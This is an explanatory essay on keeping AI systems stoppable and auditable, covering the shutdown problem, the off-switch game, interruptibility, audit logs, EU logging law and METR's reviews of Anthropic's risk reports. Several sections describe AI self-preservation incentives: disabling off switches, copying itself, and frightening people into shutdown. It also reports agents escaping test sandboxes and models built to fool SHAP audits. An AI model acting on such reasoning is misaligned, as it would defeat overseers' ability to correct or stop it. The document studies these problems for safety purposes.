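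The third law in "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that doing so allows a smooth transfer of control to others, such as a human operator. A builder can test this condition by checking whether, after the robot has protected itself, an authorised person can still stop it, correct it or take over as easily as before.

| What the pallet robot does | Acceptable? | Why |
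|---|---|---|
| Brakes at the edge of a loading dock | Yes | A supervisor can still take over |
| Leaves a job to recharge | Yes | It still stops on command |
| Ignores an unauthenticated order to speed up | Yes | The order may come from an attacker |
| Asks for a password before an emergency stop | No | It delays the person at the button |
| Avoids aisles where workers often stop it | No | It makes the robot harder to stop |
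| Blocks an update that restores slower speeds | No | It prevents correction |

Murphy and Woods allow some limits on human control. When there is very little time to react, they accept that a pilot may be unable to override software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits. A pallet robot could likewise reject a command to drive off the dock. This differs from resisting its operators because people chose the limit in advance and can change it.

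### Why a system might avoid being switched off

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is self-protection, which requires no fear of death. Suppose a robot's program chooses whichever plan it expects to deliver the most pallets. The robot delivers none while it is switched off, so the program may choose a plan that includes disabling the off switch.

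The same reasoning applies to changes in the program's goals. If engineers are about to make it value caution over speed, it will deliver fewer pallets afterwards, so the change is a loss by its current score. Omohundro therefore expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification. The later *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that a system can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out. Operators would then have to stop every copy.

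A program can only choose plans that it can find. The pallet robot's route planner cannot represent the robot's stop button, so it will not plan to disable the button. A general-purpose agent with access to the server it runs on might plan to disable its own shutdown mechanism.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the argument needs more premises. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and self-preservation can help with one goal while harming the others. Whether the agent resists shutdown depends on how it weighs these goals. This seems right, but it also means a builder can't assume the agent will weigh them well. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in contrived tests, though Thorstad considers this weak evidence about cases where continuing to run would cause a catastrophe.

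### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would have reason not to disable its off switch. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

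Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switch off: 0
- wait for a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot does better by waiting for a person's decision because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or shutting down, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

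Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.5. But if she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.95 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.05 × (−20) × *e* = 9.5 − 10.5*e*

This falls below 8.5 once *e* exceeds 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

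| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is unsure of itself has reason to wait even for a rather poor judge, while a very confident one has reason to bypass a good judge. This is a problem when the confidence is unjustified. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that acting is right when the true odds are 60%. By its own calculation, it should bypass a person who is wrong 3% of the time. But acting is worth −2 on average, while waiting for her decision is worth about 5.6.

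Waiting for her can be worse than acting only if she wrongly refuses good actions. If she approves a bad one, the result is the same as if the robot had acted alone. If she catches 14% of bad actions, about as many as the testers caught in Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command, then for the robot that is 95% sure, waiting is worse than acting once she wrongly refuses more than about 1.5% of good actions. Careless review therefore lets mistakes through and also weakens the robot's reason to accept review.

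For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general rule:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the best alternative. μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about the action's value U. The slope π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot's uncertainty favours waiting, but only if the person's decisions depend on how good the action is. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler's decision to press it is unlikely to depend on whether stopping is a good idea.

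A designer could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The robot would then wait more often but choose worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

The result also depends on what the robot is uncertain about. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent whose programmers told it to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It is unsure how to do this, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. If the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, it would still resist, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

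In the basic game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the person and the AI each know things the other does not. Giving either of them more information can make the AI wait for the person's decision more often or less often, so a builder can't assume that a better-informed system will be easier to stop.

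People can also look more erratic than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that developers usually train models on forced choices between two answers. Someone who can't rank the answers may choose differently on different days. A system that treats this inconsistency as error, and has no uncertainty of its own, will calculate that it should bypass that person. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would help.

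### Keeping interruptions out of what a robot learns

A robot can learn to avoid its operators without planning anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person must shut down the robot if it is outside and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, outdoor trips therefore bring an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though carrying boxes is the more important job. A pallet robot could learn in the same way to avoid the aisle where workers most often press stop.

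Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on one term in the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate an action's value as the immediate reward plus a discounted value for what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

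If a person forces the robot to stop, the Sarsa learning algorithm includes the forced stop in its estimate of future reward. Q-learning still uses the best action available, so it is safely interruptible in this sense. Sarsa is also safely interruptible if it uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

The proof for these two methods assumes that the reward correctly describes the task and that the robot can keep trying every action in every situation. Constant interruption could prevent this, so in the proof, some presses of the button have no effect early in training, and the chance that a press works then rises towards 100%. But an emergency stop must work every time. A builder could do the early training in simulation, where a missed stop hurts nobody, or keep the stop fully reliable and accept some bias in what the robot learns.

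It is also unclear whether every learning method can be fixed this easily. Orseau and Armstrong mention policy-search methods as a doubtful case, and developers now use such methods to train language models. Scheduled stops may need a different solution, because a robot that shuts down at 2 am every night should finish or secure its load beforehand.

### Making shutdown worth neither more nor less

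Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to do more than accept interruptions. Their agent tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs its safety measures or at least reports that they are broken. When it modifies itself or creates other agents, it also preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down.

They tested this idea on a simple model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on doing its task if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose doing the task scores 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but interfering lowers the task's score to 9.

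| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If an agent gets too little reward for shutting down, it does best by preventing anyone from pressing its shutdown button. If it gets too much, it does best by getting the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving until the alarmed programmers respond. When the rewards for shutting down and for continuing are equal, the agent is indifferent to being shut down and leaves the button alone. But if interfering had no downside for the agent, even a small difference between the rewards would bring back the incentive to interfere.

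An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button, since it gains nothing from a working one. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, adds that an agent can obey a shutdown command and still leave the shutdown incomplete, because if it has already created other agents that don't obey, they can keep running after it switches itself off.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception and manipulation rewards an agent for finding ways to influence people that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never has a reason to search for such ways, but they did not know how to build one.

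The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalized the difficulty in a 2025 paper. In Benavoli and colleagues' summary, he proved that an agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and that one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. He also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The first result rests on six assumptions. Most are ordinary rules of consistent choice, for example that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputable is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

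Thorstad disputes that assumption, arguing that a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that takes it seriously may conclude that continuing is dangerous. Thorstad adds that an agent that respects people's wishes won't regard ignoring a request as equivalent to obeying it. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad answers that developers would only need to train this aversion separately if the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore warnings.

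Thorstad's argument works best for emphatic warnings about catastrophe, the case he set out to discuss. But the stop must also work when a supervisor wants to move a rack and gives no reason. Such a request contains little evidence of danger, so Thornley's worry still applies to an agent that doesn't value compliance for its own sake.

One remedy based on Thornley's work trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad gives an example in which an agent has two moves left but can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects two coins, while the neutral agent presses it only about half the time and so collects fewer on average. The loss grows with the number of coins the agent could have reached. Some loss is unavoidable if an agent is not to extend its own life whenever doing so would earn more coins. But if running out of battery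 counts as the end of a run, a pallet robot trained this way might not recharge.

### Giving the stop command priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict order of priorities. If a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a stop command and each job is worth 30, the bonus outweighs three unfinished jobs but not four. An infinite bonus would solve this, but the robot could no longer tell a good job from a bad one, because infinity plus 30 is no larger than infinity plus 10.

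Their solution is to give the robot a lexicographic utility. It ranks options first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and uses the value of the jobs only to break ties, so no number of jobs can outweigh an instruction to stop.

The proof assumes that the value of complying doesn't depend on the task and that the robot receives the instruction correctly. It also relies on surrounding infrastructure to bring the system to a safe state, as a qualified pilot does when an autopilot switches off. The model begins after the person has decided whether to order a stop, so it doesn't address an agent that persuades the person not to give the order.

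Benavoli and colleagues show that a system may not learn this ranking reliably from examples of people's preferences, and they recommend building it in. An engineer can write the ranking into the pallet robot's planner, but it is much less clear how to build it into a language model, because developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than by writing out its priorities.

### An AI whose goal is to shut down

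*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) propose making shutdown the system's main goal. In Conitzer's version, the system sits in a weak sandbox (an isolated computing environment) inside a much stronger one, with the shutdown button between them. While the system can't reach the button, its best option is to pursue its secondary goal of being helpful. If it becomes dangerously capable, it escapes the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

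Any dangerous ability must therefore also open the inner sandbox. If the worry is unrestricted internet access, developers could set up a website that triggers the shutdown when the system visits it. Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous system, given four assumptions:

- any system capable enough to be dangerous is more capable than it needs to be to reach the button;
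- developers test a system between these two levels before building a stronger one;
- that system presses the button at once;
- developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and presents the proof as a way to show what could go wrong. The last assumption seems the least likely to hold, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox. Days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their test environment, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow development, as Perez reports. They would have had less reason to do so if they had expected each company to stop on its own.

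The goal of being shut down also carries risks. Soares and colleagues objected that a system that can't reach its shutdown button might try to frighten people into pressing it, though Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on a system that one day finds a way to shut itself down. The idea seems more useful as an extra safeguard, which is how Conitzer presents it, than as the main one.

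### Rules that developers give their models

Perez sees real progress on the problem of resistance but no robust solution. Developers write down how their models should behave and train them accordingly. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately in charge to correct them, retrain them or shut them down. A model may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or copy itself elsewhere to get its way. For now, Anthropic gives this rule priority even over the model's broader ethical judgement, because training may have produced bad values that nobody has noticed.

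The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instead limits models to goals that follow from their instructions and prohibits them from adopting goals such as self-preservation or evading shutdown.

These documents show what the companies want, but training may produce something else. For example, a model might reason during training about how its actions will shape future models, and try to protect goals that it believes its developers want. The same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The model can also be mistaken about what its developers want, and they would correct that mistake by retraining it. A builder therefore needs stops that work without the model's cooperation, such as revoking its credentials.

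### Obeying the wrong person

An agent can also be too quick to obey. The agent in Perez's example was fooled by a stranger posing as its owner, and it did more than shut down. If a builder gives stop commands absolute priority, those commands should only make the agent reach its safe state and stay there. Deleting data, changing settings and handing over access should require proof of identity.

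Similarly, Murphy and Woods's second law requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. Asimov's robots, by contrast, had to obey any human order that didn't endanger people, even an order to destroy themselves. Under Murphy and Woods's law, a robot might ignore a hacker, or ask a superior to confirm an order that exceeds the speaker's authority. A pallet robot should still obey a stop command from anyone nearby.

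Checking identities doesn't stop a fully obedient system from carrying out bad orders, because the person commanding it may be malicious or wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on what they really want can outperform one that follows their literal instructions. But the agent has to be right about what they want, and an overconfident agent will overestimate how well it knows this.

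Anthropic's constitution distinguishes between obeying people and not resisting them. If thieves steal a model, it should stop helping them, but it should still not deceive them, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. A bad commander could then stop the model's useful work but could not direct it to do harm.

A model's willingness to refuse orders cannot be relied on as a safeguard if the commander can retrain the model, because retraining can remove that willingness. A model that resisted bad retraining would have to judge which retraining was bad, and a model with bad values would judge wrongly. It is safer to control who can retrain the model, for example by requiring two people to approve any change.

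## Keeping records that an outside auditor can use

If a company requires two people to approve any retraining of its model, an outside auditor can check those approvals only if someone recorded them. Speed caps, stops and restarts need records for the same reason.

After the pallet robot breaks a worker's leg, an investigator would probably start by feeding the recorded sensor readings into the robot's software to see whether it takes the corner fast again. This works only with the exact software that was running that afternoon, including the speeds it had learned the night before, so the company must archive every version as well as record its number. If the software makes random choices, as language models usually do, a second run may go differently, so the log must also contain the original outputs.

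The auditor also needs to know what the supervisor saw. An entry reading "no intervention" looks bad for the supervisor unless the log also shows that her camera feed had frozen a minute earlier.

The settings help to distinguish a design fault from misuse. Suppose the robot took the corner at 2 metres per second. If the maker shipped it with that speed as the cap, the design is probably at fault. If the warehouse manager raised the cap from 1 to 2 despite a warning in the manual, it looks more like misuse. A log of speeds would be the same in both cases.

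| Field | Example | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 14:32:07.4, record 88,213 | The order of events, and whether a record is missing |
| Software version | Version 5.2, with speeds learned on 11 May | What to replay |
| Inputs | Laser scan, position, weight of load | What the robot detected |
| Output | Take corner 9 at 2 m/s | What the software decided |
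| Limits in force | Cap of 2 m/s, set by the manager on 3 April | Who allowed it |
| Display | Camera picture frozen since 14:31 | What the supervisor could see |
| Human action | Stop pressed at 14:32:09 by supervisor 4 | Who intervened, and when |

For a software agent, the log should also contain its instructions, the commands it ran, the credentials it used and the systems it could reach.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates why that last item matters. Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems four times during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the search missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. Staff found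 that batch in August 2026 while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The first search would have been much easier if the records had included a field showing whether there was actually an internet connection. Copying that field from the test plan would have repeated the mistake in the models' instructions.

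### Making tampering visible

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log since the accident. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the data changes, and nobody can practically construct different data with the same fingerprint. The chain works like this:

1. The logger combines the first record with a fixed starting value and computes a hash, H<sub>1</sub>.
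2. It combines H<sub>1</sub> with the second record to compute H<sub>2</sub>, and so on, so that H<sub>n</sub> = hash(H<sub>n−1</sub>, record n).
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company's control, such as an insurer or a timestamping service.
4. The auditor recomputes the chain from the records and compares the result with the hashes the outsider holds.

If someone changes record 500, H<sub>500</sub> and every later hash change too, and the auditor sees the mismatch. The method depends on step 3, because without an outside copy, an employee can alter a record and recompute the rest of the chain. For six months of logs, this would take an ordinary computer a few hours at most. Even with hourly copies, someone can still alter records made since the last copy.

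A hash chain proves only that the records are unchanged. If a faulty sensor reported an occupied aisle as empty, the chain preserves that error. The software being logged should also be unable to edit the log or switch it off.

### How long the law says to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale. The article specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

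The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which will cover the pallet robot first, sets longer periods. Road vehicles have rules of their own:

| Rule | What to record | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | At least six months |
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions, and versions of safety software | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems | One year after collection |
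| UN Regulation 157 | Switches between driver and system, takeover demands, emergency manoeuvres, failures | 2,500 entries, or about six months of use |
| German Road Traffic Act | Time and place of switches between driver and system | Deletion after six months, or three years if there was an accident |

Six months is a short time to keep logs. The January incident at Anthropic came to light about seven months later, so a company that deleted its logs at the legal minimum would probably have had no record of it left. In the warehouse, the records from March, when the robot still took the corner slowly, could be gone by late September. Losing them may also matter if the injured worker goes to court.

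The five-year period in the Machinery Regulation might not help, because it covers safety software and the software that learns speeds arguably isn't safety software. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which might include a learned speed, but this duty appears among the rules against corruption and seems aimed mainly at tampering. A maker could therefore keep every record the regulation clearly requires and still be unable to show how the speed rose.

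The regulation also requires both logs "exclusively" for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It gives the warehouse's insurer or safety auditor no right to read them, so a buyer who wants either of them to have access should include that right in the purchase contract.

### Crash recorders and the ethical black box

Since July 2024, new cars in the EU must have an event data recorder. It stores data such as speed and braking from about five seconds before a crash until just after it, and it may not store anything that identifies the owner. Investigators can use this data to reconstruct a collision, but not to establish whether a person or a computer was driving, so UN Regulation 157 requires a separate record for that. Neither record would explain the accident at the corner very well, because its cause built up over two months.

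In "The Case for an Ethical Black Box" (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store its sensor data and relevant internal states. Investigators could then find out how and why the robot caused an accident, and so establish who was responsible. Flight recorders are valuable partly because independent investigators have the legal power to open them, so a robot's recorder that only its maker can read is not much better than an ordinary engineering log.

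Winfield later chaired the group that drafted IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the main professional body for electrical engineers. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 requires a manual with examples of expected behaviour. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. For investigators, the levels depend largely on what the system records.

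A buyer can use the standard to write a testable contract, such as one that requires level 4 for investigators and level 2 for users. But the standard doesn't specify which level a pallet robot needs, and the higher levels for users are of little use if the reasons the system gives are untrue.

### What to store and what to drop

Storage is cheap for text and expensive for video. Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots, each logging 10 events a second at 500 bytes per event:

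50 × 10 × 500 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 21.6 GB a day

This comes to about 4 TB in six months, which fits on a single hard disk. If each robot also records video at 5 megabits a second, the video adds 2.7 TB a day, or nearly 500 TB in six months.

Video of nothing happening is the obvious thing to drop. The robot could hold the last minute of video in temporary memory and save it only after a trigger, such as hard braking or a press of the stop button. With 20 triggers per robot per day, the video shrinks to 37.5 GB a day. But triggers preserve only what the designer expected to matter. A robot that passes a worker too closely without braking would not set off a trigger, so the company should also save some video at random.

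The records should include software versions, settings and human interventions, which take up very little space. If each robot's learned speeds fill 80 kilobytes, nightly copies for all 50 robots take up about 1.5 GB a year. Those copies would show when the corner became dangerous.

Keeping logs longer conflicts with privacy. A log that can prove a supervisor pressed stop also shows how often she pressed it and when she left her desk. Her employer could use it to rank her against her colleagues, and she might then hesitate to press stop. To protect her privacy, the employer can replace names with codes, let only an accident investigator match codes to names, and delete personal details earlier than technical ones.

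Deleting a record breaks a hash chain unless the designer has planned for it. The designer can chain the hashes of the records instead of the records themselves, so that the company can delete a worker's data and keep only its hash. Each record should include a long random number, which the company deletes with the data. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short entry, such as a name, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

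Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way, because the information a maker most wants to hide may be what the auditor most needs. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and examine the software on the maker's premises, but readers of her report then have to trust conclusions they can't check.

### Types of audit and the access they need

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Access needed | Main weakness |
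|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The company | Everything, including drafts and staff | The auditor's career depends on the company |
| Commissioned | The company | Raw records, systems to test, interviews and a right to publish | The company sets the terms and need not invite the auditor back |
| Independent | A regulator, court or other outside body | Legal power to demand and preserve records | The auditor may not know the system well |

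An auditor who sees only a company's summary can check its reasoning but has to trust its facts. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk from the company's models acting on their own. Anthropic published it alongside an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. METR accepts no payment for such work, but Anthropic decided what METR could see, so the review was closer to a commissioned audit than an independent one.

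### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. The report also includes a review by Claude, which can't count as an outside check when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

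Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

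Readers need to know why METR agreed with Anthropic, because the reason affects how well the assurance holds for later models. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the assurance weakens with every more capable model, whereas assurance based on good safeguards might last longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version still led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

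METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. It spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it concluded that the public report understated how much AI research was speeding up. In May, with less data, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could therefore tell from partial evidence that an argument was weak, but it needed internal data to show in which direction the report was wrong.

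More access also brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Evaluators with employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and several AI companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system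 access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier still need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Apollo will have six people there for four months. They may publish what they learn from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently, and they can say so if OpenAI declines to attest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,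 had promised.

Critics object that these teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The volume of transcripts supports his point. If six people each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need more than 600 working years to read 481 million, and more than twelve to read just the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged.

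Auditors can instead read a random sample. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a certain problem, a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and the six could read it in about two weeks. Sampling works for common problems, but to find four incidents among hundreds of millions of records, auditors need software to search the logs. Anthropic used Claude for the second stage of its own scan. Planted incidents can test such a search, just as planted mistakes test a human overseer.

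Evaluators may also be captured by the companies they evaluate, because the companies choose them and can stop inviting them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies provide the access and computing credits it uses, so it is not fully independent operationally. Its published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that this hasn't made it timid so far. Having a regulator appoint the evaluators would remove much of the problem, if the regulator could find enough qualified people outside the companies.

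Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged to readers of METR's November assessment that its redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a road map" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

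A second evaluator with access to the same unredacted evidence could check the first evaluator's conclusions without making the evidence public. OpenAI's four assessors are unlikely to check one another's conclusions this way, because each has a different focus.

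## Testing whether a system's explanations can be relied on

Even an evaluator who can read every log may not learn why a system made a particular decision. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan and prints the reason "income too low". The evaluator can confirm from the log that the software printed those words, but not that her income had anything to do with the refusal.

Whether an explanation is useful depends on who needs it. A rejected loan applicant wants grounds to contest the refusal, or at least to know what to change. A loan officer who can overrule the software has perhaps two minutes and needs something she can check, such as the income figure it used. An investigator looking into a hundred complaints needs the real cause and can spend weeks finding it. The reason printed on the refusal might help the officer spot a mistyped salary but still mislead the investigator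 about the cause.

### Rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one used for credit scoring. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

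Annex III also includes systems that monitor workers, so a worker could probably use Article 86 if the pallet robot's software reported her for blocking its path and her employer disciplined her. The worker whose leg the robot broke could not use it, because the article doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only as part of a product.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually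 applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement. It may be appropriate to explain also how far different data would have changed the result.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't bar access to trade secrets in every case.

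The word "actually" matters most because it means a plausible but false reason doesn't satisfy the law. The customer can't tell a false reason from the real one, but an authority could if it tested the software.

### Three ways to explain one loan

Suppose the bank calculates a score from income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and years in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 60 points:

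score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years

The applicant earns €30,000, owes €6,000 and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 60 − 18 + 12 = 54. The model is simple enough that anyone with the formula can work out its result for any applicant. As long as the bank uses that formula, the explanation can't differ from the decision.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that she would have been approved if her income were €3,000 higher. This gives her a target without disclosing the formula. But if owing €2,000 less would also have been enough, a bank that gives only one counterfactual is choosing which option she hears about. The explanation also holds only for the version of the software that refused her. If the bank retrains it, she may earn the extra €3,000 and still not get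 the loan.

A feature attribution divides the gap between her score and some baseline among the inputs. The average applicant scores 76, which is 22 points more than she does:

| Input | Average applicant | This applicant | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €36,000 | €30,000 | −12 |
| Debt | €4,000 | €6,000 | −6 |
| Years in job | 4 | 3 | −4 |

The applicant's income looks like the main problem with one baseline, but it adds six points if the bank compares her with applicants of her own age, who earn €27,000 on average. Both calculations are correct, so an attribution means little unless the baseline is given.

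For models that nobody can interpret directly, tools such as SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a decision by running the model many times with some inputs replaced. The replacements can produce applicants who could not exist. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that detected the artificial cases and discriminated by race only on real ones. An auditor should therefore not rely on these estimates alone when the model's owner has a reason to hide how it makes decisions.

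### Changing the supposed cause

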